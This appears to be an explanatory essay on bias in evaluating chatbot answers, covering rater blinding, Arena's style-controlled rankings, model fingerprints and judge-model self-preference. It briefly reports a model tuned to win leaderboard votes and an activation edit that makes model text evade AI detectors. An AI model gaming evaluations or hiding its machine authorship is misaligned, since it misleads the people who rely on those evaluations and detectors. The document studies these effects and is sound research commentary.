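Judging by the published numbers, the answers' accuracy scores alone cannot explain the experts' guesses in the guideline benchmark. If an expert attributed every answer that scored at least, say, 4 for accuracy to a model with the guideline, the index would be the share of answers with retrieval that scored at least 4, minus the share of answers without retrieval that did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference between the two average scores is the sum of these gaps for cutoffs of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which here is 0.61. Unless retrieval made scores at or above one of these cutoffs less common, no single gap can exceed 0.61, so guesses based on a cutoff would be right at most 80.5% of the time.

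The experts were right 98.5% of the time, so they must have used something besides the accuracy score, and length is an obvious candidate. The raters in this study were therefore not blind, though the CONSORT group's worry is sound in general.

A check can also be useful when nobody knows why raters guessed as they did. If the average index is close to 0, suspicion can have little effect on the comparison between human and machine answers. If it is far from 0, suspicion could have distorted the comparison, and researchers need other evidence to tell whether it did.

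### When to ask for the guess

Researchers who ask raters to guess whether a machine wrote an answer before rating it may create the suspicion they are trying to measure, as the Airbnb experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests.

Asking raters who wrote each answer only after they have rated the whole set keeps the question from influencing their ratings, but their ratings can still influence their guesses. They may also recognise patterns across the set that weren't apparent at the start.

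In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, Alnomasy, Alrashedi and colleagues (2026) had 27 nurse educators score 50 multiple-choice exam questions, half written by ChatGPT and half by educators, without mentioning AI. They then asked the raters to guess the source of each question. The raters were right 51.4% of the time, which gives an index of 0.03. Exam questions are short and follow a fixed pattern, and the researchers had put them all into the same template, so few clues remained.

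Alnomasy and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked. This is reasonable for the comparison of averages, although many educators may still have suspected particular questions. The timing of the educators' guesses is less certain, because the paper also describes a guess "after each MCQ". If they had to guess before scoring the next question, they were already thinking about ChatGPT when they gave every score after the first.

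The psychologists in the therapy study scored all the lists one at a time, then made their guesses by comparing lists in pairs. Their success with pairs is therefore only a rough guide to what they would have suspected while scoring.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking a second group of similar people to guess the sources without rating anything. The question could not affect the raters' scores, and the guessers would have no scores of their own to influence them. But they might still silently judge the quality of the answers, and their guesses would not show which raters had been suspicious.

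### Splitting the ratings by guess

In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings of people who guessed right with those of people who guessed wrong. They paired German essays by medical students with counterparts by ChatGPT 3.5, and gave two pairs each to 35 academics from medicine and the humanities. The academics had a week to decide which essay in each pair came from the chatbot. They were right in 48 of 69 cases (70%), an index of 0.39.

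The raters wrote down their guesses about each essay's source before the interviews in which they graded the essays, and learned the true sources only afterwards. Among the medical experts, those who had guessed right gave the students' essays clearly better grades than the chatbot's for style, logic and scientific quality. This might suggest that readers who can recognise a chatbot's essays also see that they are worse.

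But the same pattern can appear when the essays are equally good. Suppose 100 readers each see one pair. Half prefer the student's essay by one grade, and half prefer the chatbot's by the same margin. Every reader assumes the student wrote the essay they prefer.

| Guess | Readers | Average lead of the student's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 1 grade |
| Wrong | 50 | −1 grade |
| All readers | 100 | 0 |

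The readers who guessed right are the ones who preferred the student's essay. Splitting readers by whether they guessed right creates a difference in each half, though there is none overall.

Raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer can produce the same table. The academics in Doru's study decided which essay came from the chatbot before they graded it, so they may have marked it down for that reason. The reasons they gave suggest they also inferred the source from the writing. They often mentioned repetition and a lack of coherence, and many who had guessed wrong said they had underestimated the students or overestimated ChatGPT.

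The academics gave the students' essays better grades for their use of sources whether or not they had guessed the author correctly. If those grades had depended only on who the academics thought had written each essay, those who guessed wrong would have given the chatbot's essays the better grades.

It is safer to keep all the raters in the comparison and report the blinding index next to it. In the example, dropping everyone who guessed right, so that only "blind" raters remain, would leave the 50 readers who preferred the chatbot's essay and give it a lead of a whole grade. In the guideline benchmark, it would leave about 22 ratings out of nearly 1,500.

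### Evaluations that call themselves blind

Most of the healthcare evaluations reviewed in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* did not report whether their raters were blind. The review recommends that researchers hide the source of the answers and describe how they did so. Vollmer and colleagues did both in their first round, but most of one system's answers still cited the guideline.

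Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026) describe their blinding more carefully in *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*. They had three doctors score answers by three chatbots about a childhood bleeding disorder, and they call the method "model-name blinding rather than complete style blinding". Each chatbot kept the same code letter for all 40 questions, so a doctor who formed an opinion of chatbot B early on could apply it to every later answer marked B.

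The scores fit the possibility that the doctors rated the chatbot instead of the answer. All three gave every answer by GPT-5.3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a 4 out of 5 for completeness, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4.95. Gemini's answers were longer, at 473 words compared with 284 and 328, so they may have been more complete. But it would be surprising if 80 answers to such different questions were all equally complete. Giving the chatbots new letters for each question would have made it harder to rate them this way.

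Comparing blind ratings with open ones is a direct way to test whether blinding matters. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had five physicians in Israel give both kinds of rating. In the first stage, the physicians put 25 difficult cases from their own practice to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, and rated the 75 results. In the second, they submitted 25 new cases, which researchers put to the same three systems. The researchers also wrote their own answer to each case, and the physicians rated all the answers without knowing the source of each.

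The median rating of the machine's answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90). The stages differed in much more than blinding, so this does not show that blinding makes no difference. The second stage used new cases, and the researchers chose the prompts and gave all the answers a similar length, layout and style. In the first stage, the physicians could ask up to ten questions per case until they were satisfied, which may have raised their ratings and offset any penalty for knowing that a machine had answered.

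The study could also have missed a modest effect. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 0.26 to 0.52 points, depending on how much the ratings varied. The physician label in the forum experiment raised ratings by about 0.3 points. They do not report asking the physicians to guess the sources in the second stage either. The physicians knew that a person had written one of the four answers to each case, and they rated the human answers higher for reliability and clarity. They may have recognised these answers as human or found them better.

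## Anonymous votes between chatbots and the style they reward

Some blind evaluations compare chatbots only with each other. The best known is Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became LMArena in 2025 and took its present name in January 2026, when it had more than 5 million users a month.

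The site reveals the models' names as soon as someone votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on named models do not affect the ranking. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking.

Voters know that machines wrote both answers, so they have no reason to mark down only one of them as machine-written. Style can still decide a vote, because people may prefer one answer's style or recognise from it a model they already favour.

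### From votes to a ranking

A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every chatbot a strength, β, and assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B)

Suppose chatbot A wins two thirds of its votes against B, and B wins two thirds against C. The odds are 2 to 1 in each pairing, so A should beat C with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. A logistic regression finds the chatbot strengths that best fit all the votes.

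These strengths measure what voters prefer, whatever their reasons. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the researchers who then ran the site asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. They suspected that voters were rewarding length and layout, so they added four features to the regression. This version is called style control:

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

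Each z compares the two answers on one feature: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), or the number of lists, headings or bold passages. It is a normalised version of

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens give 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. Each coefficient γ measures how much its feature helps an answer win.

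LMSYS does not say how it normalised the differences. If it divided them by their standard deviation, as is usual, the last column of the next table shows how often a model would beat an equally strong one when its answer is one standard deviation higher on that feature alone.

| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Coefficient with formatting only | Wins against an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
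| Length | 0.249 | – | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 50.8% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 50.5% |

Length mattered far more than layout. When the researchers left length out of the analysis, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, probably because voters favored longer answers, which tend to contain more lists.

The adjustment moved several models a long way. "Hard prompts" is a separate ranking for difficult questions.

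| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Four of these models tied for sixth place overall before style control and ranged from fourth to eighteenth after it. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its own figures show no change overall and a rise of one place on hard prompts.

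A small coefficient can still matter for a particular model, because the model's rank depends on how much its style differs from its rivals' as well as on how much voters care about that style. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when the regression adjusted for length alone, but to 8th when it adjusted for formatting alone.

### What style control leaves in

Style control cannot distinguish padding from explanation. A model may answer maths questions better because it writes out its reasoning, which also makes its answers longer. The regression then attributes some of its votes to length and lowers its estimated strength, even though the reasoning improved the answers. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and hoped to run randomised trials that vary length and formatting directly.

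The effect of any feature left out of the regression remains part of the models' estimated strengths. In April 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to the regression. A language model sorted tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost even to very negative ones, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

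With style control, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena had already complained, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that its experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". The ranking without style control had therefore favored a model that Meta had tuned to please people.

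The same style adjustment does not suit every task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently, and went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for that ranking. Arena has since published its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

Bias from loyalty to a company is harder to remove. If a tenth of voters recognise a model and always choose it, and the rest split evenly between it and an equally good rival, the model wins 55% of the votes. That raises its log-odds by 0.20, almost as much as the 0.249 for length. Because the advantage is there in every comparison, the regression counts it as part of the model's strength.

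### Recognising a model without its name

Loyalty can affect votes only if voters recognise the models. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether a chatbot's answers contain enough information to identify it. They trained a program on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The program identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

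Length and layout explained little of this success. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when the researchers asked the models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Evaluations that match answers by length or layout therefore still leave plenty of clues to their source.

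Most of the clues were in the choice of words. Shuffling the words of an answer hardly reduced accuracy, and the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly!", for example, while Claude was more likely to refer to "the text provided". The content also held clues, since accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the answers.

This result does not show how often human voters recognise a model, because voters do not study 10,000 labelled answers from each chatbot first. But even with only ten training examples, the program identified about 40% of answers by the four smaller models, compared with 25% by guessing. Arena also names both models after every vote, and the same kind of feedback helped the Czech participants in the study by Milička and colleagues.

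Arena filters out votes from conversations in which users ask the models who they are, which are less than 4% of the total. The filter doesn't catch voters who recognise a model by the phrases it often uses. Asking voters to guess the models' names would show how common such recognition is.

In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into anonymous comparisons partway through. It found that voters favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, and added a correction for this to the regression. Voters may have preferred a style they had already chosen or got used to, but a company's models may also be better at continuing each other's conversations.

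### How post-training produces a style

Post-training can turn a mild preference into a habit. In one common form, developers use people's choices between answers to fit a Bradley-Terry score for each answer, then train the model to write answers that score highly. They also penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the ideal balance multiplies the odds of writing one answer rather than another by

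e^(difference in score / weight of the penalty)

If two answers are equally good but the longer one scores 0.249 higher, people would choose the longer one 56% of the time. If the model was equally likely to write either before training, and the weight of the penalty is 0.1, training raises the odds of the longer one by a factor of about 12, so the model writes it 92% of the time. Real training only approximates this result, but the calculation shows how a slight majority preference can come to dominate a chatbot's answers.

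Arena also shares some of its users' conversations with developers, who can train their models on them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Familiarity with such questions could explain some of this gain, so the result does not show how much came from style.

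In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether post-training makes text recognisable. They compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models. Both continued the same openings of human-written news articles, essays, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. The researchers kept only continuations whose length was within 20% of the human continuation's.

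Their first measure, overlap density, shows how closely a text follows wording that people have used before. For each of the N words in a text, a program finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a huge collection of public text from before 2023. The density is the average length of these runs:

overlap density = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

In all five genres, density was highest in the human text, lower in the base model's and lowest in the post-trained model's. A low density doesn't make a text worse, since original writing would also score low.

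The second measure was how often detection programs flagged a text as machine-written. Pangram, the most accurate of them in the researchers' tests, flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. Both programs missed most of the base models' texts, so a text isn't recognisable just because a machine wrote it.

Part of the gap came from the prompts, because the base models received plain text to continue while the post-trained ones received instructions in a chat format. When the researchers gave both models in three pairs the same plain text, the post-trained versions still had detection rates 31 to 90 percentage points higher. Post-training may explain why readers could not recognise GPT-3, which had none, but could learn to recognise ChatGPT.

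### Removing part of the style

Anand and colleagues also looked for the style inside the models. As a language model writes, it represents the text at each step as a long list of numbers, which mathematicians treat as a vector. The researchers averaged these vectors for a base model and for its post-trained version, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction in which post-training had shifted the model. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *x* is one of the model's vectors, they replaced *x* with

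*x* − α(*x* · *v*)*v*

With α = 1, this removes the component of *x* along *v*. The model needs no new training. The researchers calculated a direction for each layer from 25 examples, kept the one that most reduced Pangram's detections, and tested it on 500 other texts.

| Post-trained model | Flagged by Pangram before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98% | 3% |
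| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 63% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 99% | 93% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 96% | 90% |

The rate fell by at least 73 percentage points in seven of the 11 models the researchers tested. In a separate check with four of these models, removing random directions lowered it by at most 1.6 points, so the effect was specific to the direction they had found. Other detectors, which the researchers had not used to choose the direction, also mostly flagged fewer texts.

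The change also made the writing somewhat worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the altered texts 0.76 points lower for fluency than the ordinary post-trained ones, though still 0.81 points higher than the base models' texts. Removing the direction more strongly reduced quality further. The direction must therefore contribute to how well a post-trained model writes, as well as to its recognisable style.

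Tulu and OLMo hardly changed, so a single direction does not capture the style of every model. The study also cannot show which part of post-training is responsible: example answers, raters' preferences, safety training or something else. Sun and colleagues add another possible source, since a model trained on another model's answers can inherit its habits. Anand and colleagues did not ask people whether the altered texts sounded less artificial, and a text that Pangram classifies as human-written might still sound like a chatbot to a reader.

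### Do the features that win votes give machines away?

Some of them do. The next table compares each feature's effect on Arena votes with its value as a cue in the studies of human and machine text.

| Feature | Effect on votes | Value as a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Clear advantage | An easy clue next to short forum replies, but human-written government reports were usually longer than the machine's |
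| Lists | Slight advantage | Some form of enumeration in 76% of the machine's answers on Zhihu and 18% of the human ones |
| Headings and bold text | Slight advantage | Common in machine text, but datasets often lose the formatting of human text |
| Cheerful tone | Advantage over a neutral one | Russell's experts took unbroken enthusiasm as a sign of a machine |

Lists are the clearest example of a feature that makes an answer much easier to recognise as machine-written but does little to win votes. According to the Arena coefficients, they barely improve an answer's chances once length is taken into account. Sounding like a machine is no disadvantage in an Arena vote, because machines wrote both answers. In a blind comparison with a doctor's answer, a list could make a rater suspect that a machine wrote it.

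The overlap is only partial, though. Sun and colleagues could still recognise models easily without lists or bold type, mainly from the words the models used, and style control doesn't measure whether voters like those words. A model could probably become much harder to recognise and still keep the features that win votes.

### Is it a fault to sound artificial?

People who count artificiality as a fault can point out that readers experience an answer's style along with its content. An answer that opens with a stock phrase, praises the question and ends by repeating itself wastes the reader's time even if every fact is right. LMSYS accepts that style is part of what people prefer, although it built a way to adjust for it. Anand and colleagues treat a narrow, uniform style as an unwanted side effect of post-training, and want methods that keep models helpful and safe without producing that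 style.

The opposing argument is that an answer about a clicking knee is no less useful because it resembles other chatbot answers, so a rater who marks it down for that reason is judging its source. To distinguish this label effect from dislike of the writing, we can ask whether readers would still object to the same sentence if they believed a person had written it.

Others argue that a chatbot should not sound like a person in the first place. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, link human-like language to excessive trust, emotional dependence and people revealing private information. They measure it with a score called HumT, which uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely the start of a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" rather than "it said":

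HumT = log [P("he said" or "she said" + text) / P("it said" + text)]

The score measures how personal a text sounds, so an encyclopaedia article can score low even though a person wrote it. A greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero, and computer code scores below zero. Answers by language models scored lower than human answers to the same questions, but higher than ordinary web text.

In five large collections of people's choices between answers, including votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers sounded less human on average, as measured by their HumT scores. The differences were small. The largest was about 4%, in PRISM, a collection of ratings by people in 75 countries. For greetings, however, people preferred answers that sounded slightly more human.

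These comparisons used the same questions but different models. In several of the paper's examples, the more human-like answer also came from a weaker model, such as one that claimed to be 30 years old. People may have rejected such answers because they were bad rather than because they sounded personal.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to isolating tone by training a version of Llama 3 to sound less human. On 500 questions where the tone clearly differed, people preferred the new version's answer 40% of the time and the original's 36%, not a significant difference. Some missed the friendliness of the original, while others found the new answers clearer or objected to a machine saying it was sorry when it "[does] not feel things".

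The evidence that users prefer a less human tone is therefore weak, and Arena's finding that cheerful answers beat neutral ones seems to suggest the opposite. But the two measures differ, because an answer can be cheerful without using "I" or claiming to have feelings, and HumT covers only the first 300 characters, where greetings and offers of help tend to be.

People may like a tone that leads them to trust a chatbot too much, so the argument about harm does not depend on what users prefer. Cheng and colleagues found that answers with higher HumT scores also scored as socially closer (a correlation of 0.87) and lower in status (−0.80). But they also used GPT-2 to calculate these ratings, and they did not test whether the answers changed how much anyone trusted or depended on a chatbot.

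The complaints that chatbots sound too artificial and that they sound too human are partly about the same phrases. Asked for the capital of Malawi, a chatbot might reply "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe." Cheng and colleagues class this as extremely human-like because it is chatty and expresses a feeling and a doubt, yet many readers would recognise "Happy to help!" as a chatbot's stock opening. "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" avoids both problems. Anand's team wanted models to sound less artificial and Cheng's wanted them to sound less human, and both ended up with more direct answers.

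## Language models as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive. The experts in GDPval took over an hour per comparison, and a language model could score thousands of answers in that time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) lists the advantages of model raters as close agreement with people, scale, consistency and low cost.

On some tasks, models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* compared a panel of three models with experts on 80 summaries. The panel's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.87, while a single expert's scores correlated with the mean of the other experts' at 0.82 on average. But the panel's score for one quality, such as fluency, correlated with the experts' scores for other qualities almost as well (0.85), so the panel mostly measured an overall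 impression. Results were worse in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, which tested freely downloadable models on German clinical text. Replacing the experts with a model reversed the winner in 42% of paired comparisons, and the models preferred machine-written text to human-written.

Using a language model as the rater may not remove the problem of suspicion. Language models learn from human writing, including what people write about AI, and their scores can depend on features that differ between human and machine answers. This can happen even when researchers withhold the source and start a new session for each answer, so that earlier answers cannot influence the score.

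### The same passages with the names swapped

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested how authorship labels affect the ratings of people and language models. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the story of a small incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plain story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 models, all released by mid-2025, chose which of two passages better captured a given style. Some comparisons had no labels, some had correct labels, and the rest had the two labels swapped.

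| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Models that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The shift is the share with swapped labels minus the share with correct ones:

61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 percentage points for people

64.1 − 29.8 = 34.3 percentage points for models

The passages stayed the same, so only the labels can explain the shift. Swapping changes both labels at once, so the shift is larger than the effect of revealing the true authors. With correct labels, GPT-4's passages lost 7.5 percentage points among people and 19.6 among models, compared with no labels. The shift was larger for each of the 13 models than for people.

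We can convert the shifts into standard deviations to compare them with the label effects in other experiments. If a human label improves the impression of a passage by L, GPT-4's passage is at a disadvantage of L under correct labels and has an advantage of L under swapped ones. The formula for pairs then gives

L = [z(share with swapped labels) − z(share with correct labels)] / √2

L is about 0.25 for people and 0.63 for models. The figure for people is close to the 0.26 standard deviations found for relationship advice and the 0.34 found for sympathetic replies.

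### What the rewordings tested

The original labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". They contrast a named author with a product, so a model might have favoured text labelled as Queneau's because of his reputation rather than because a human wrote it. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment on models, using two other pairs of labels.

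| Labels | Correct | Swapped | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| "AI-authored" or "Human-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
| "written by an award-winning AI" or "written by a human" | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |

Haverals and Martin call these shifts comparable to the original one, but the neutral wording removed about a third of the original shift. That third probably came from the original wording, including Queneau's name. The rest is a preference for human authorship as such, since even an award did little to help the AI. Nobody tried the new labels on people, so we don't know how much larger the models' shift would be than people's if both groups saw neutral labels. The models' preference under neutral labels (L of about 0.42) is still larger than people's under the original labels.

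One exercise required writers to avoid the letter "e", a rule that anyone can check. Queneau's translator followed it, while GPT-4 broke it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it in 12 of 31 trials with correct labels and 6 of 33 with the false label, so mislabelling did not make them more likely to choose it. Language models are poor at checking individual letters, and GPT-4o Mini even praised the faulty version for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". Judging this exercise may therefore have been as subjective for the models as judging the other styles.

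Asking a model for its reasons does not solve the problem. In a second study, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with passages written by all 14, and swapping the labels reversed their choice in about a third of 5,846 cases. Their explanations changed to match. Under correct labels, GPT-4o Mini praised the phonetic spelling in Queneau's Cockney version as "vibrant and lively". With the labels swapped, it called the same passage "overly exaggerated and difficult to follow" and chose the other one. Both explanations seem to be about the text, so a researcher who read only one would have no sign that the label had mattered.

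Haverals and Martin suspect that models have picked up people's prejudice against machine art from their training text and from post-training on human preferences. They did not test either explanation.

### A preference without recognition

Withholding the labels removes this effect, but a model rater can still favour one source. *The Unreliable Judges*, from June 2026, compared 71 human experts with six language models as raters of free-text answers. Neither group could reliably tell whether a person or a machine had written an answer, yet the models strongly favoured the machine's answers. The models' scores, unlike the experts', were related to surface features such as length and variety of vocabulary.

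Longer answers may also be better, so the researchers ran two further tests. In the first, they looked for traces of length in a model's hidden states, the kind of internal vectors that Anand and colleagues had edited, and then altered those states directly. They concluded that length was a major cause of the models' preference for machine answers.

For the second test, they shuffled the questions and answers, so that a rater might see a question about a clicking knee followed by advice on an unrelated complaint. Such an answer should score badly, however well written it is. Short answers lost their high scores, but long ones kept theirs. Part of the difference could be that long answers contain more general advice that also suits other questions. But a model that checked whether an answer addressed the question would still have marked down most of the long answers.

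A rater can therefore favour a source without recognising it. Suppose a model adds 0.2 points for every 100 words in an answer. ChatGPT's answers in the forum study were about 160 words longer than the physicians', so they would score about 0.32 points higher for length, even if the model guessed at random who wrote each answer. Bang's index would then be 0 and suspicion would not distort the ratings, but the comparison would still be unfair. A blinding check can detect only bias that depends on guessing the source.

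Studies disagree on whether models favour longer answers more than people do. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 did. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covered several languages, models and people both slightly favoured longer answers, but people did so a little more. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, models chose the longer one about 60% of the time. Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so the experts in *The Unreliable Judges* may have been unusual in ignoring length.

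### Do models prefer their own answers?

Researchers call it self-preference when a model rates its own answers above those of other models or people. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found it even though nobody told the models which answers were theirs. It suggests that the cause is familiarity, which researchers measure with perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each word)

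Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the text has a perplexity of 10. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for it, so a model that scores predictable text higher will favour its own answers even if it doesn't recognise them, much as a rater who likes long answers favours ChatGPT.

Familiarity would also explain why the bias remains when a different model does the rating. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) argues that models favour text that matches their own learned patterns, whoever wrote it. Philipp (2026), in *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution*, found that model raters gave better scores to models with a related architecture, whatever the language of the text.

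However, a model may rate its own answer higher because it is better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) separates this case from favouritism with a second set of judges. The self-preference is legitimate if they also prefer the model's own summary, but not if they prefer the other one. This test can still mislead when a question is too hard for the rater, because errors of judgement may then look like favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identified a flaw in earlier measurements and found that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

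### Identical content marked "your own"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed clues in wording and style by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing stories. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times. Their selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

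The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without labels. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than the others', by as much as 1.09 points. But nearly every other model also gave high ratings to the selections of Kimi K2.6, the model with the largest gap. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each rater, and left out two models that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

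This is some evidence against familiarity as an explanation, since a model's own choices should be familiar to it. But sentences that somebody else wrote are a weak test of a model's familiarity with its own prose.

For the second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a model had scored almost equally, one its own and one by another model. They presented each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Identical content scored higher when labelled as the model's own, by 0.29 points for coherence, 0.32 for whether the story seemed worth telling, 0.53 for originality and 0.57 for how well the ingredients depended on one another. Which model had actually made the selection made no difference.

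Six models gave higher scores to text labeled "your own" and lower scores to text labeled "another language model" than to text with no label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "your own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "another language model". In a repeat with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "your own" label raised scores by 0.20 points overall but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Both labels named a language model, so the study measures a preference for the rater's own work rather than for machines over people. This preference matters most when a program prompts a model to review and improve its own draft.

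### Labels that hardly mattered to models

Other experiments found much weaker effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 machine-written statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement once without a source label and once with each of nine labels, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Attributing a statement to a language model changed average agreement by between −0.85 and +0.60 percentage points compared with no label. Attributing it to "a person" also changed it by less than one point.

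Three of the four models agreed less with a statement when told they had written it, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found for quality scores. Naming a nationality had a far larger effect. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.18 percentage points overall and by 24.43 points on international relations. Its explanations included the objection that the statements did not match what a Chinese person should say. Germani and Spitale infer that the models' agreement depended partly on whether a statement fit the views expected of its author.

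In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that labels influenced people more than they influenced language models. They showed 505 Americans comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending the fear of snakes because it was a tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels, and rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5.

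| Stated source | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

People rated faulty comments 0.82 points higher when they were labelled as human-written than when they were labelled as AI-written, but the label made no clear difference to ratings of sound comments. Unlabelled comments were rated no higher than those with an AI label, so people seem to have been lenient towards supposed humans rather than harsh towards machines. The label had little effect on ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no difference between labels was significant after correction for multiple tests.

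*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 study of health answers, also reports more favouritism in people than in models. When people did the rating, the odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as great for human answers as for machine answers. For models rating answers from their own family, the figure ranged from 0.79 for MedGemma to 1.66 for Gemini. These ratios alone do not prove bias, since people may have preferred the human answers because they were better.

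### Why the results differ between tasks

| Study | Task | Labels compared | Effect in models | Effect in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | Choose the passage that fits a style | Human and AI, swapped | 34.3 percentage points, or 23.1 with neutral wording | 13.7 percentage points |
| Chae and colleagues | Score story ingredients from 1 to 7 | Own and another model's | 0.29 to 0.57 points | Not tested |
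| Germani and Spitale | Rate agreement as a percentage | Language model and none | −0.85 to +0.60 percentage points | Not tested |
| Nahar and colleagues | Score faulty logic from 1 to 5 | Human and AI | No significant difference | 0.82 points |

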